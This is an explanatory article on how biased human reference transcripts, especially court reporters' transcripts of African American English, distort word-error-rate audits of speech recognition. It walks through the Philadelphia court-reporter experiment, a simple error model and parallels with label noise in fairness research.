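# Evaluating AI Transcription When the Reference Transcripts Are Biased

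## Reference transcripts and how transcription accuracy is scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Jurafsky and Martin note in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) that transcribing speech was one of the earliest goals of computer language processing. Voice assistants, automatic captions and medical dictation now use ASR. Courts and lawyers in the United States also rely on private transcription services, some of which use ASR and some of which employ people. Walker (2026) compared the two methods in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* and found that both produced more mistakes on Black English than on the standard variety.

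Evaluators measure how often a transcription system is wrong by comparing its output with a reference transcript, which a person has made by listening to the same recording. They treat the reference as correct. This works well if the reference is nearly perfect, or at least about equally imperfect for everyone whose speech is being tested. For speakers of some dialects, there is good reason to doubt that either condition holds.

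### From a recording to a score

The evaluator runs the recording through the ASR system to get a transcript to compare with the reference. According to Mississippi State University's *Evaluation Metrics* lecture, a program first aligns the two texts word by word, then counts the differences. Without alignment, a single missing word would shift every later word out of place and make the rest of the sentence look wrong. The program looks for the alignment that needs the fewest edits.

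Those edits come in three kinds. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a word that the output lacks, and an insertion (I) is a word that the output adds. With N for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a woman says "She be at the store on Sunday." In African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, this means "She is usually at the store on Sundays." The transcriber writes exactly what the woman said, and the ASR system produces "She at the door on a Sunday."

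| Reference | she | be | at | the | store | on | – | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR output | she | – | at | the | door | on | a | Sunday |
| Edit | | deletion | | | substitution | | insertion | |

There are three edits and seven words in the reference, so the WER is 3/7, or about 43%. Insertions count in the numerator but not in N, so an output with many extra words can score above 100%. WER also counts every word equally, so the stray "a" raises the score as much as the missing "be", even though few readers would notice the "a" and the "be" means that she goes there regularly.

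The formula measures the distance between two texts and doesn't use the audio. The differences are called "errors" because one text is assumed to be correct. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to compare pairs of human transcripts. This worked because the calculation is the same whichever text the evaluator treats as correct.

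The best-known audit of racial disparities in ASR, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), relied on this assumption openly. It tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using transcripts by human experts as the "ground truth". Average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The assumption was fairly safe for the Black speakers because their interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language. According to Heuser and colleagues, several researchers familiar with AAE had written and corrected that corpus's transcripts. An auditor who orders transcripts from an ordinary supplier has no assurance that the transcribers are familiar with AAE.

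Human reference transcripts contain mistakes even when dialect isn't an issue. Researchers at Mississippi State University revised the transcripts of a widely used collection of American telephone conversations and reported cutting the human word error rate from roughly 10% to 2%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compared their revision with an earlier, partly corrected release and found a smaller difference, 5% of words, partly because it excluded differences that came only from the two projects' transcription rules.

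Estimates of human accuracy also vary. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), three transcribers worked independently and a senior transcriber then checked each one's work, which lowered the error rate of all three. The best checked transcript differed from the reference on 6.8% of words in one set of phone calls. An earlier study had put human error on that set at 11.3%, and the gap seems to come mostly from how many words each study's transcribers left out. A claim that a system has reached "human level" therefore depends on which transcribers it was compared with and how carefully someone checked their work.

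### What court reporters do, and what their certificates cover

Court reporters' transcripts matter most here. These reporters attend trials, administrative hearings and depositions (sworn testimony a witness gives outside the courtroom), and they produce the written record that appeal courts rely on. According to *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021), they usually type phonetic code on a stenotype machine at more than 200 words a minute, then translate it into ordinary text.

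Federal law requires the record of court sessions to be verbatim, which ordinarily means word for word. Transcription companies use "verbatim" more narrowly, for transcripts that keep fillers such as "um", false starts and interjections; their "non-verbatim" transcripts allow light editing. Alger points out that people who read court transcripts expect reporters to "clean up" speech that sounds ungrammatical. Reporters can therefore face professional pressure to correct words they are legally required to record exactly.

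Professional associations and state bodies certify court reporters by examination. The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), a US body for stenographers, describes its entry-level test in *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)*. Candidates take down three five-minute dictations: a literary passage at 180 words a minute, a judge's instructions to a jury at 200, and question-and-answer testimony at 225. They then have 75 minutes to transcribe their notes and need 95% accuracy on each dictation. A separate multiple-choice paper covers technology, industry practice and professional ethics. The state exam in Texas Courts' *Court Reporters Certification* uses the same speeds and pass mark. Kansas Courts' *Rule 308* expresses the pass mark as a count, allowing at most 57 errors in five minutes of testimony at 225 words a minute, or about 1,125 words.

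Some thresholds are higher. The Court Reporters Board of California requires 97.5% on a proceeding that four people read aloud at 200 words a minute. The American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers (AAERT) tests people who work from recordings. Under its *Exam Instructions and Guidelines*, candidates can replay the audio with a foot pedal. According to its *Important Updates*, AAERT lowered the required score from 98% to 95% for exams after March 26, 2026, so the common phrase "95% or 98%" is now partly out of date.

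These percentages differ slightly from one minus WER. CalDRA's *Grading Guidelines For The California Certificate in Realtime Reporting Exam*, from the state's association of deposition reporters, count omitted punctuation as an error, while WER usually excludes punctuation. They also count "date" in place of "dates" and "act" in place of "acted" as errors, so examiners hold candidates to the exact grammatical form the speaker used. In CalDRA's examples, that form is always a standard one.

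Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) write in *Testifying While Black* that certification does not evaluate the ability to transcribe nonstandard dialects, and Alger likewise finds no requirement of proficiency in any of them. In a blog post with the same title, Jones and Kalbfeld add that the exams draw mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges and test speed, accuracy and technical jargon. A certificate is therefore good evidence that its holder can transcribe a judge who speaks Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, at 200 words a minute, but very weak evidence that they can transcribe a witness who speaks another dialect. When Jones and colleagues tested working reporters in Philadelphia on AAE sentences, none of them reached 95% accuracy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers argued certification should also test accuracy in AAE.

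### African American English and four of its rules

Linguists describe AAE, also called Black English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), as rule-governed, though many people take it for careless standard English. Rule-governed means that its speakers follow consistent patterns and that some sentences break them. *Black English for Lawyers* (Walker, 2025) gives the example that "She tall" is a good AAE sentence and "I tall" is not. Schools don't teach that rule, just as they don't teach English speakers to say "the big red Canadian ball" instead of "the red Canadian big ball".

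Four features of its grammar cause much of the trouble in transcripts.

The *null copula* is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". AAE speakers can leave the verb out only where standard English could contract it, and never where it would be "am". "I don't know who she" is impossible in AAE because standard English doesn't allow "I don't know who she's".

*Habitual "be"* marks something that happens regularly. "The coffee be cold" means that the coffee is always cold, whereas "the coffee cold" means that it is cold now. People unfamiliar with the form can easily confuse the two. Walker saw a lawyer interpret a client's remark that a woman "be drunk" to mean that she was drunk on one occasion, when the client meant that she was habitually drunk.

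*Stressed "been"*, which linguists often write as BIN, places an event or the start of a state in the distant past. "She BIN married" means that she married long ago and is still married. Many people who do not speak AAE hear a shortened "she has been married" and conclude that the marriage is over. Ordinary spelling does not show stress, so even a transcript with every word right can lose this distinction.

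*Negative concord* is the use of several negative words to express one negation, as in "I didn't see nobody" for "I didn't see anybody". Spanish and Greek also use it. The negatives do not cancel each other, although the Illinois Supreme Court, as quoted by Walker, called such phrases "forbidden, self-cancelling usage" in 2008.

AAE differs in sound as well as grammar, so a listener who knows the grammar may still mishear words. Speakers may drop the last consonant of a cluster, turning "test" into "tes", and "court", "coat" and "caught" can sound nearly alike.

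Not every Black American speaks AAE, and many AAE speakers switch between it and the standard variety, sometimes within a sentence. Koenecke and colleagues counted AAE features per word in a sample of their recordings and found about four times as many in Princeville, North Carolina, as in Rochester, New York. The median WER was 0.38 in Princeville, while Rochester's was 0.20, close to the figures for the white speakers in California. With only 13 speakers from Rochester and 21 from Princeville, the pattern might not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that averaging over all Black speakers in an audit can hide how badly a system transcribes those who use the most AAE features.

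### How a reference departs from the speech

When someone transcribes AAE or any other speech, the text can differ from the spoken words for several reasons, and an evaluator needs to distinguish those reasons.

One reason is mishearing, where the transcriber tries to write what the speaker said but gets the words wrong. Jones and Kalbfeld describe a Philadelphia reporter who heard "He a delivery man" and wrote "he's Larry, man", which added the standard verb but lost the man's occupation. Walker cites a 2015 police case in which "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning "I'm going to be admitted", became "I'm fit to be admitted". The incorrect version reads smoothly, so someone with only the transcript would be unlikely to check it.

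A transcriber who rewrites may hear the words correctly but then put them into standard grammar, which Alger calls "sanitizing" dialect. This can be nearly harmless, since "he's a pastor" means the same as "he a pastor". But changing the habitual "be" in "the coffee be cold" to "is" turns a complaint about the coffee in general into a description of one cup. Rewriting can also remove ambiguity that should be kept. In AAE, "The man saw John went to the store" may mean that the man who saw John went to the store, and Walker warns stenographers against tidying such sentences because the tidy version may exclude the correct reading.

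The remaining reason is a transcription convention, a rule about what to write down. A transcriber who drops "um" and a repeated "I" because the client ordered a clean transcript has made no mistake. Heuser and colleagues define transcription style as the set of choices a transcriber makes where more than one would be reasonable. Conventions still affect scores, because if the reference omits every "um" and the ASR system writes them all, each one counts as an insertion. But the evaluator can usually find out the rule and adjust for it, and people of every background say "um".

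The boundaries are not always clear. Some people see writing "going to" for "gonna" as a convention, while others see it as rewriting. A reader also can't tell from a reference that says "he's a pastor" whether the transcriber misheard the sentence or corrected it. Finding out requires going back to the recording and, ideally, asking the transcriber.

The evaluator, however, scores against whatever the transcriber wrote. If the reference for "he a pastor" is "he's a pastor", an ASR system that writes exactly what the man said gets one word in three wrong, a WER of 33%. A system that changes his grammar as the transcriber did gets a perfect score. There is some reason to expect software to tend to make such changes. Koenecke and colleagues ran both versions through GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher for phrases to which the model assigns lower probability.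 The perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

An audit could still compare groups with some confidence if transcribers misheard or rewrote what speakers said equally often for every group, and if the systems under test did not share those mistakes more often for one group than for another. A court reporter's certification is no reason to assume even the first condition. Suppose an audit reports a WER of 10% for AAE speakers and 8% for SAE speakers, but the transcribers misheard or rewrote what AAE speakers said more often. The two-point gap may then reflect errors in the references as well as errors by the system.

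## How accurately court reporters transcribe African American English

To measure how often a transcriber mishears AAE, auditors need recordings whose exact words they already know, because a second transcriber checking the first may mishear the speaker too. Jones and Kalbfeld, working with the lawyer Ryan Hancock and the linguist Robin Clark, therefore asked AAE speakers to read prepared sentences aloud. They played the recordings to working court reporters in Philadelphia and compared the reporters' transcripts with the script. They got the idea from the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, where they watched a witness, Rachel Jeantel, deny having said something that a faulty transcript attributed to her.

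### The Philadelphia experiment

Twenty-seven reporters volunteered, about a third of the city's official pool. Their jobs required certification at 95% accuracy. According to VICE's *Court Reporters May Be Writing Down Black People’s Testimonies Wrong*, none had training in AAE.

Nine native speakers, four women and five men from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, each recorded 83 sentences. The researchers chose the sentences from real speech to cover 13 features of AAE. These included the null copula, habitual "be", stressed "been", negative concord, "tryna" to express intention ("When you tryna go to the store?"), and the absence of the possessive "s" ("where my baby pacifier at?"). Some sentences combined several features, such as "She be talkin' 'bout 'why your door always locked?'", which means that she often asks why your door is always locked.

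For each sentence, the reporters heard a warning tone, the sentence twice, and then ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe the sentence and also paraphrase it in "classroom English", which isn't part of a court reporter's job. The researchers shuffled the sentences and voices so that nobody heard one grammatical pattern many times in a row. The 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, for a total of 2,241 transcriptions.

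The researchers made the recordings in a quiet room and played them loudly, and the reporters said the audio was better than they were used to in court. The reporters also said they had more than enough time, and they often spent the last five seconds of each silence waiting.

### What the reporters got wrong

Most of the results below come from Jones and Kalbfeld's own account. Accurso's *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony* adds the range between reporters and the number of transcriptions with changed content, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* adds the share of gibberish.

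| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words correct, average | 82.9% |
| Words correct, worst and best reporter | 58.4% and 91.2% |
| Sentences entirely correct | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31% (701 of 2,241) |
| Transcriptions that were gibberish | 11% |
| Sentences correctly paraphrased | 33% |

The certificate allows one wrong word in 20. On average, these reporters got about one in six wrong, and the best of them got about one in 11 wrong. If an evaluator used their transcripts as the reference, the reference error (the share of words that the reference gets wrong) would be around 17%, or higher if the experiment didn't count added words. *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system* (Harrington, 2024) lists the experiment among those that measure correctly transcribed words instead of errors. Such a measure may not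 penalize a word added to an otherwise perfect sentence, whereas WER would count it as an insertion.

The errors were also concentrated in a minority of sentences. Jones and Kalbfeld's example sentences average about six words. If reporters had got 17% of words wrong at random, they would have transcribed only about a third of six-word sentences entirely correctly, but they did so for almost 60%. All the errors were therefore in the other 40% or so, and if those sentences were about as long as the rest, reporters got roughly two in five of their words wrong. A reference transcript like this would be reliable for most sentences but nearly useless for a large minority, which the average accuracy of 82.9% doesn't show.

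Some of the errors would be obvious to anyone proofreading the transcript. One reporter turned "He don't eat meat" into "He's bindling me", and another left a sentence partly in raw stenotype code. Without the recording, though, a proofreader couldn't recover what the speaker had said. Jones told VICE that some errors did no harm because nobody could interpret them. Such errors don't mislead anyone, but the testimony is still lost.

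Other errors are hard to notice because they look like ordinary English. One reporter heard "That cop partner been got transferred", which means that the transfer happened a good while ago, and wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The transcription adds a name and loses the information about time. About three-quarters of the transcriptions with errors changed the content in ways like this.

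Some reporters replaced the n-word because they were unwilling to write it, not because they misheard it. AAE speakers can use the word to refer to themselves, and these reporters often misunderstood who it meant. In one sentence, the speaker said that he himself got home a long time ago, but a reporter wrote "He got home", which makes it a statement about another man. Evaluators should count such replacements as errors, even if reporters consider them polite.

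Jones and Kalbfeld give inconsistent figures for how often court reporters failed to paraphrase accurately. They first put the failure rate at 77%, but later write that reporters paraphrased 33% of sentences correctly, which would make it 67%. The later figure is the one to use, because The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported 67% and Accurso gives a comprehension rate of 33%. The 77% may be a slip. Jones and Kalbfeld may have confused it with the proportion of faulty transcriptions that changed the content, which was also 77% (701 out of about 908), but that is only a guess.

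### Which reporters did better

Jones and Kalbfeld found that court reporters' race, gender, education and years on the job had no significant effect on their accuracy, so evaluators probably can't use these traits to find good transcribers. The result for experience suggests that reporters don't learn AAE simply by transcribing it for years, possibly because they rarely find out when they have made a mistake.

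The finding on race is weak because only seven of the 27 court reporters (about 26%) were Black, and a comparison of groups this small would miss all but a large difference. The more detailed results are mixed. Jones and Kalbfeld found weak evidence that Black reporters handled the accents better but still struggled with the grammar. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Black court reporters made fewer syntax errors but did not produce more accurate transcripts overall. Black reporters were clearly better at paraphrasing, although neither group understood most of what it heard.

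The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. With so few people, this is little more than an anecdote, but it raises the question of why Black reporters didn't have the same advantage. Jones suggested that the reporters might move in different social circles from the speakers, or that they knew the forms but regarded them as bad English. Some of the Black reporters made a point of telling the researchers that they "don't speak like that".

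Understanding a sentence and transcribing it were also fairly separate skills. Some reporters wrote every word correctly but gave a completely wrong paraphrase, and a few did the reverse. Individual reporters had particular strengths too. One white reporter got stressed "been" right every time, which surprised the researchers. An evaluator should therefore have each transcriber transcribe some AAE and check the results feature by feature, rather than select transcribers by race, seniority, or a quiz on what AAE sentences mean.

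### Attitudes toward the speakers

In comments after the test, many reporters assumed the speakers were criminals because of their voices, some thought the recordings came from criminal court, and many wished the speakers used "better" English. According to Alger, one reporter often assumed criminal activity when paraphrasing mundane sentences. Another admitted not understanding a dialect they had to transcribe every day, but blamed the speakers for this.

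It isn't clear how much these attitudes affected the transcripts, because the experiment measured accuracy and recorded opinions but didn't test whether reporters with harsher opinions made more errors or more incriminating ones. Harrington explains that listeners combine the sounds they hear with their expectations of what the speaker is likely to say, and that they depend more on expectation when the sound is poor. A reporter who expects to hear about crime might therefore interpret an unclear word as related to crime. For an evaluator, this would be worse than random error because it would bias the reference transcript against the speaker.

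The reporters had unlimited time to correct their transcripts, and many chose not to, which Alger takes to mean that they were, at best, apathetic about AAE speakers' needs. But rereading the notes does little for a reporter who never understood the sentence, and Jones and Kalbfeld write that all of the reporters wanted to improve. They describe the reporters as professionals whose training didn't match their task and who held beliefs about language that many people learn at school.

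Working conditions probably contribute as well. Under Philadelphia's court protocols, reporters are supposed to ask for clarification when unsure what they heard, but many told the researchers they felt discouraged from doing so.

### From the test to the courtroom

The 17% word error rate may overstate the errors in transcripts of AAE speakers' testimony in Philadelphia, because several features of the experiment probably made it harder than court. The researchers chose sentences for their dialect features, while a real witness also says many things that sound much the same in any variety of English. Speakers who switch between AAE and the standard variety may also use more of the latter in court. The sentences came without context, whereas a lawyer's question usually indicates what the answer will be about. The speaker also kept changing, so reporters had little chance to get used to any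 one voice.

Lawyers can also help. Qawi Abdul-Rahman, a defense attorney in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he might repeat a question to get an answer that sounds more mainstream, or explain an expression himself. This works only if the lawyer notices the problem. If the prosecutor objects and the judge agrees that the explanation isn't relevant, the lawyer has to stop.

In other respects, the experiment was easier than transcribing in court. The reporters heard every sentence twice, in clear audio, without interruptions and with plenty of time. Witnesses in court may mumble, cry or talk over lawyers, and they usually say things only once.

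Harrington's own experiment gives some idea of how much audio quality can matter. Harrington asked 135 untrained British people to transcribe 24 short extracts from mock police interviews, all spoken in standard southern British accents. The recordings were mixed with noise at three levels, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. They got a median of about 92% of words right when the speech was 6 decibels louder than the noise, 76% when the two were equally loud, and 48% when the noise was 3 decibels louder. Few courtrooms are that noisy, and court reporters are far more skilled than these participants. Still, even with a standard accent, accuracy fell by about 16 points between the lowest and middle noise levels, which is more than the 12 points by which the Philadelphia reporters missed their accuracy standard.

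There are good reasons to expect either fewer or more errors in court than in the experiment, and the experiment doesn't show which reasons matter more. Finding out would require people who know AAE well to check official transcripts against a sample of court recordings. The question is slightly different for an evaluator scoring ASR on interviews or phone calls, because the people who make those reference transcripts can usually replay the audio.

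### The missing comparison with standard English

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 12-point shortfall is due to AAE. As Jones and Kalbfeld describe it, the reporters heard only AAE speakers, so there is no score for the same reporters transcribing SAE under the same conditions.

The certification exam is a poor substitute for testing the reporters on equivalent SAE sentences, because it uses long, mostly legal dictations, while the reporters in Philadelphia heard unrelated everyday sentences. Passing the exam once also doesn't prove that a reporter is still 95% accurate years later. If the reporters would have transcribed 90% of words correctly on equivalent SAE sentences, the gap between the dialects would be about 7 points, and at 98% it would be about 15.

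There are still good reasons to think that court reporters transcribe AAE less accurately than SAE, and that the gap isn't small. Many of their errors occurred where AAE differs from SAE, as when "been" became "Ben". Harrington's untrained listeners got about 92% of words right on their country's standard accent with some background noise, while the best of the certified reporters got 91.2% on AAE with none. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the gap, but it is hard to believe that professionals would have missed one word in six if the same sentences had been in SAE. Walker's comparison of the two varieties supports the same conclusion.

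An evaluator can easily add the missing comparison by having speakers who are comfortable in both varieties record each sentence twice, once in AAE and once in SAE with the same meaning. The difference between a transcriber's two scores would directly estimate the gap for that transcriber. Adding sentences with standard grammar spoken in an AAE accent would help show whether accent or grammar causes more errors. At least one sentence in the Philadelphia test, "Did you go to the hospital?", seems to have been of this kind, but one sentence isn't enough to separate the effects of accent and grammar.

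### Evidence from other dialects

AAE isn't the only variety that courts have recorded badly. Walsh's *Interpreting the transcript* examines the transcript of an Aboriginal land claim in northern Australia. Some of its problems were simple mishearings, but the more difficult ones came from deep cultural differences between the speakers and the people who recorded them. Similar disputes have involved speakers of Jamaican Creole in Britain and the United States and of Krio, a creole from Sierra Leone, in New York. We can't calculate an error rate from individual cases like these. Jones, Kalbfeld and their colleagues planned to study Appalachian English in courtrooms next.

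Experiments on British accents provide more systematic evidence, although they tested ordinary listeners, not court reporters. Harrington's participants included 70 people with a standard southern accent and 65 with other accents from elsewhere in Britain. The southerners' odds of getting a word right were 19% higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, understanding the standard accent is easier for speakers of other accents than the reverse, because everyone in Britain hears it on television and radio. Court reporters who speak SAE have the harder task when they transcribe AAE.

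Two earlier experiments that Harrington summarizes did test the harder direction. Adank and colleagues (2009) played sentences in southern English and Glaswegian accents to listeners from London and Glasgow, who judged whether each sentence was true. In quiet, each group did about equally well on both accents. With moderate noise, the Londoners did worse on Glaswegian, while the Glaswegians still managed both. Smith and colleagues (2014) asked people to write down what they heard over cafeteria noise and found the same imbalance. Each group was also more accurate on its own accent than the other group was, so lifelong exposure to the standard accent had not made the Glaswegians quite as good at understanding it as people who spoke it.

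This helps to explain why a profession that works mainly in SAE would have more trouble with AAE than AAE speakers have with SAE. It doesn't explain why the Philadelphia reporters had a great deal of trouble with AAE even in clean audio, when the Londoners had no particular trouble with Glaswegian without noise. Part of the difference may be that the Londoners only had to judge whether sentences were true, which is easier than writing down every word. Another likely reason is that the AAE sentences differed from the standard in grammar as well as accent, so a listener who caught every sound could still get the words wrong.

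American results give less support to the idea that sharing a speaker's dialect ensures accurate transcription. Clopper and Bradlow (2008), also summarized by Harrington, had listeners from different parts of the United States transcribe four regional accents in noise. Everyone transcribed General American, the national standard, most accurately, and the listener's own dialect made no significant difference. Listeners from the North even transcribed General American more accurately than their own accent. None of the four accents was AAE, and the sentences were short and ended in highly predictable words, so the result may not carry over to testimony. But together with the scores of the Black reporters in Philadelphia, it gives evaluators a reason to test transcribers who grew up with a dialect as carefully as those who didn't.

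## How errors in the reference distort measured accuracy

As the "he's a pastor" example showed, a mistake in the reference counts against a system that gets the word right, but not against one that makes the same mistake. How much a faulty reference changes a system's score therefore depends on how many mistakes the reference contains and how many of them the system also makes.

### One word at a time

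In a simplified model, the system and the reference each have one word for every word the speaker says, and each of those words is either right or wrong. Let *s* be the true error, the share of the speaker's words that the system gets wrong, and let *r* be the reference error, the share that the reference gets wrong. Let *b* be the share that both get wrong, and *a* the share that both get wrong in the same way, as when the speaker says "been" and both write "Ben".

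| System | Reference | Share of words | Counts as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 − *s* − *r* + *b* | No |
| Wrong | Right | *s* − *b* | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | *r* − *b* | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | *b* − *a* | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | *a* | No |

Adding up the three rows that count gives the measured error, *d*:

*d* = *s* + *r* − *b* − *a*

A word that the system and the reference both get wrong is included in *s* and in *r*, but the evaluator can count at most one error there, so we subtract *b* once. If the two mistakes are identical, the evaluator counts no error, so we also subtract *a*.

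In real scoring, transcribers and systems omit some words and add others, so the words don't pair up one to one, and the alignment program may match a wrong word with an unrelated one. WER also divides by the number of words in the reference, not the number the speaker said. The results below are therefore approximate, but the same reasoning applies.

Subtracting *s* from both sides shows that measured error is higher than true error if *r* is larger than *a* + *b*, and lower if *r* is smaller. When all the shared mistakes are identical, *a* equals *b*, and measured error equals true error if the system reproduces half of the reference's mistakes.

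### Four cases

The cases below use a reference error of 17.1% for AAE, from the Philadelphia experiment, and 5% for SAE, the maximum the reporters' certification allows. The other inputs are hypothetical.

| Case | *s* | *r* | *b* | *a* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0% | 17.1% | 0% | 0% | 17.1% |
| System that copies every reference error | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 0% |
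| Independent errors, AAE | 10% | 17.1% | 1.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Independent errors, SAE | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Many shared errors, AAE | 18% | 17.1% | 15% | 14% | 6.1% |
| Few shared errors, SAE | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

A system that transcribes every word correctly has a measured error of 17.1%, because every mistake in the reference counts against it. A system that makes exactly the reference's mistakes has a measured error of zero, although it gets more than one word in six wrong, so an evaluator who compared the two scores would choose the worse system.

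In the next pair, the system has a true error of 10% for both groups. Its errors are independent of the reference's, so the chance that both are wrong is the product of *s* and *r*. The two also never make the same mistake. The measured error is 25.4% for AAE speakers and 14.5% for SAE speakers, so the audit shows a gap of about 11 points when the true gap is zero.

The last pair is more worrying because the system appears to serve AAE speakers better, when it actually serves them much worse. It gets 18% of AAE speakers' words wrong and 5% of SAE speakers' words, but most of its AAE mistakes also appear in the reference. Those mistakes aren't counted, so its measured error is 6.1% for AAE, compared with 8.5% for SAE.

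More generally, the measured gap between two groups equals the true gap, plus the difference in their reference errors, minus the difference in *a* + *b*. In the reversed example, the worse AAE reference adds 12.1 points to the true gap of 13, and shared errors subtract 27.5, which leaves −2.4. Biased references can therefore exaggerate a gap, hide it or reverse it. The direction of the distortion depends on shared errors, so knowing that the AAE reference is worse isn't enough to predict it.

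False gaps of this size matter because audits report gaps of similar size. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), six commercial services had WERs 6 to 10 points higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, than for a control group. Speech affected by aphasia is probably harder for human transcribers too, so an auditor would need to estimate the reference error for each group to know how much of the gap is real.

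The 16-point racial gap that Koenecke and colleagues found is harder to attribute entirely to reference errors. If errors were independent and never coincided, the references for Black speakers would have to be about 20 points worse than those for white speakers to produce the whole gap. That is unlikely because researchers familiar with AAE wrote and corrected the transcripts.

### Label error in other fairness audits

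Evaluators of other AI systems face the same problem when the "label", the answer they treat as correct, may be wrong. For example, US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Evaluators have only arrest records to compare with its predictions, not records of actual offenses. If the police are less likely to arrest white people who reoffend, the labels are wrong more often for white defendants.

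*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how reoffending that doesn't lead to an arrest could distort the measured error rates of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It considers the possibility that white and Black defendants actually reoffended at the same rate, which would mean that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. In most of the scenarios considered, the true racial disparities in COMPAS's error rates were larger than the measured ones. For some levels of label error, the true disparity could have the opposite sign.

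The direction of the distortion depended on which people the labels had missed. If COMPAS rated an unrecorded reoffender as low risk, the tool and the label were wrong in the same way, and the evaluator would count the prediction as correct. If it rated that person as high risk, the evaluator would count a false alarm even though the tool was right. Shared errors have the same effect in transcription, except that two wrong transcriptions of a word can differ, whereas two wrong answers always match when there are only two possible labels.

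In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping up to 30% of the test labels for systems that make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone's income is above a threshold. They left the systems unchanged and measured calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a system is and how often it is right, for the largest and smallest demographic groups in each dataset. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income task, flipping 10% of labels changed calibration error by at least 20%.

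They also flipped labels in the training data, and the smaller groups were again more sensitive to the errors. Training methods designed to handle faulty labels mainly protected the majority group.

These results show that label error can distort a comparison between groups even when it is equally common in both. Some of the effect on small groups may be chance, though, since results from fewer people vary more. The researchers also flipped labels uniformly at random, and they acknowledge that real label errors may do less damage. Transcribers' mistakes on AAE are neither random nor equally common across dialects, so the experiments don't reproduce the main danger in transcription.

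Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, dealt with unequal label error mathematically. Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no classifier that seems to treat two groups equally: when an evaluator scores it on the faulty labels, both groups have the same true positive rate *T* (the share of actual positives that it identifies) and the same false positive rate *F*. If the labels wrongly record a share *e*₁ of one group's positives as negative, and a share *e*₂ of the other's, then the actual true positive rates differ by

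|*T* − *F*| × |*e*₁ − *e*₂|

Suppose *T* is 90% and *F* is 10%, and the labels miss 20% of positives in one group and 5% in the other. The hidden gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × 15, or 12 points. If the classifier matched the faulty labels perfectly, the gap would be 15 points. More unfairness can therefore go undetected in a classifier that appears more accurate.

The proof makes the strong assumption that, given the recorded label, the classifier's output does not depend on the true label. In transcription, this would describe a system that repeats the transcribers' mistakes. In the extreme case, the system above that copies every reference error would have a measured error of zero for both dialects, while its true error would be 17.1% for AAE and 5% for SAE. The hidden gap of 12.1 points equals the difference in reference error. Most ASR systems also respond to what the speaker said, so the formula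 for *d* describes them better than the theorem does.

Trying to close a gap measured with faulty labels can also do harm. Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the women's labels in an income dataset, then forced a classifier to have equal measured true positive rates for men and women. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were correct. Similarly, a developer who trains a transcription system on more transcripts by the same transcribers might close a false gap in WER by teaching the system their errors.

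Some fairness measures are less vulnerable to label errors. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) considered labels that wrongly mark some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. A decision rule trained on such labels to have equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates across both groups still did so on correct data, but a rule trained to have equal false positive rates did not. Acceptance rates don't depend on labels, and if the mislabeling is random, the members of the disadvantaged group still labeled as qualified are a representative sample of all its qualified members. WER lacks this protection because it is calculated by comparing every word with the reference.

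### Why a system may share its reference's errors

ASR systems learn from recordings paired with transcripts, many of them written by people. If those people often wrote "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor", a system could learn to add the verb. An evaluator who hires transcribers with similar training and habits will get references with the same change, and the system's mistake will count as correct. This can happen even if the developer has never seen the test recordings.

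The training and test transcripts may even come from the same supplier. In 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition systems, added private test recordings from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI to stop developers from tuning systems to its public tests. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that systems trained on similar data from those companies could have an advantage. A reader pointed out in the comments that both companies sell training data to speech recognition developers. Keeping the recordings private prevents systems from memorizing them, but systems can still learn how a supplier's transcribers usually write.

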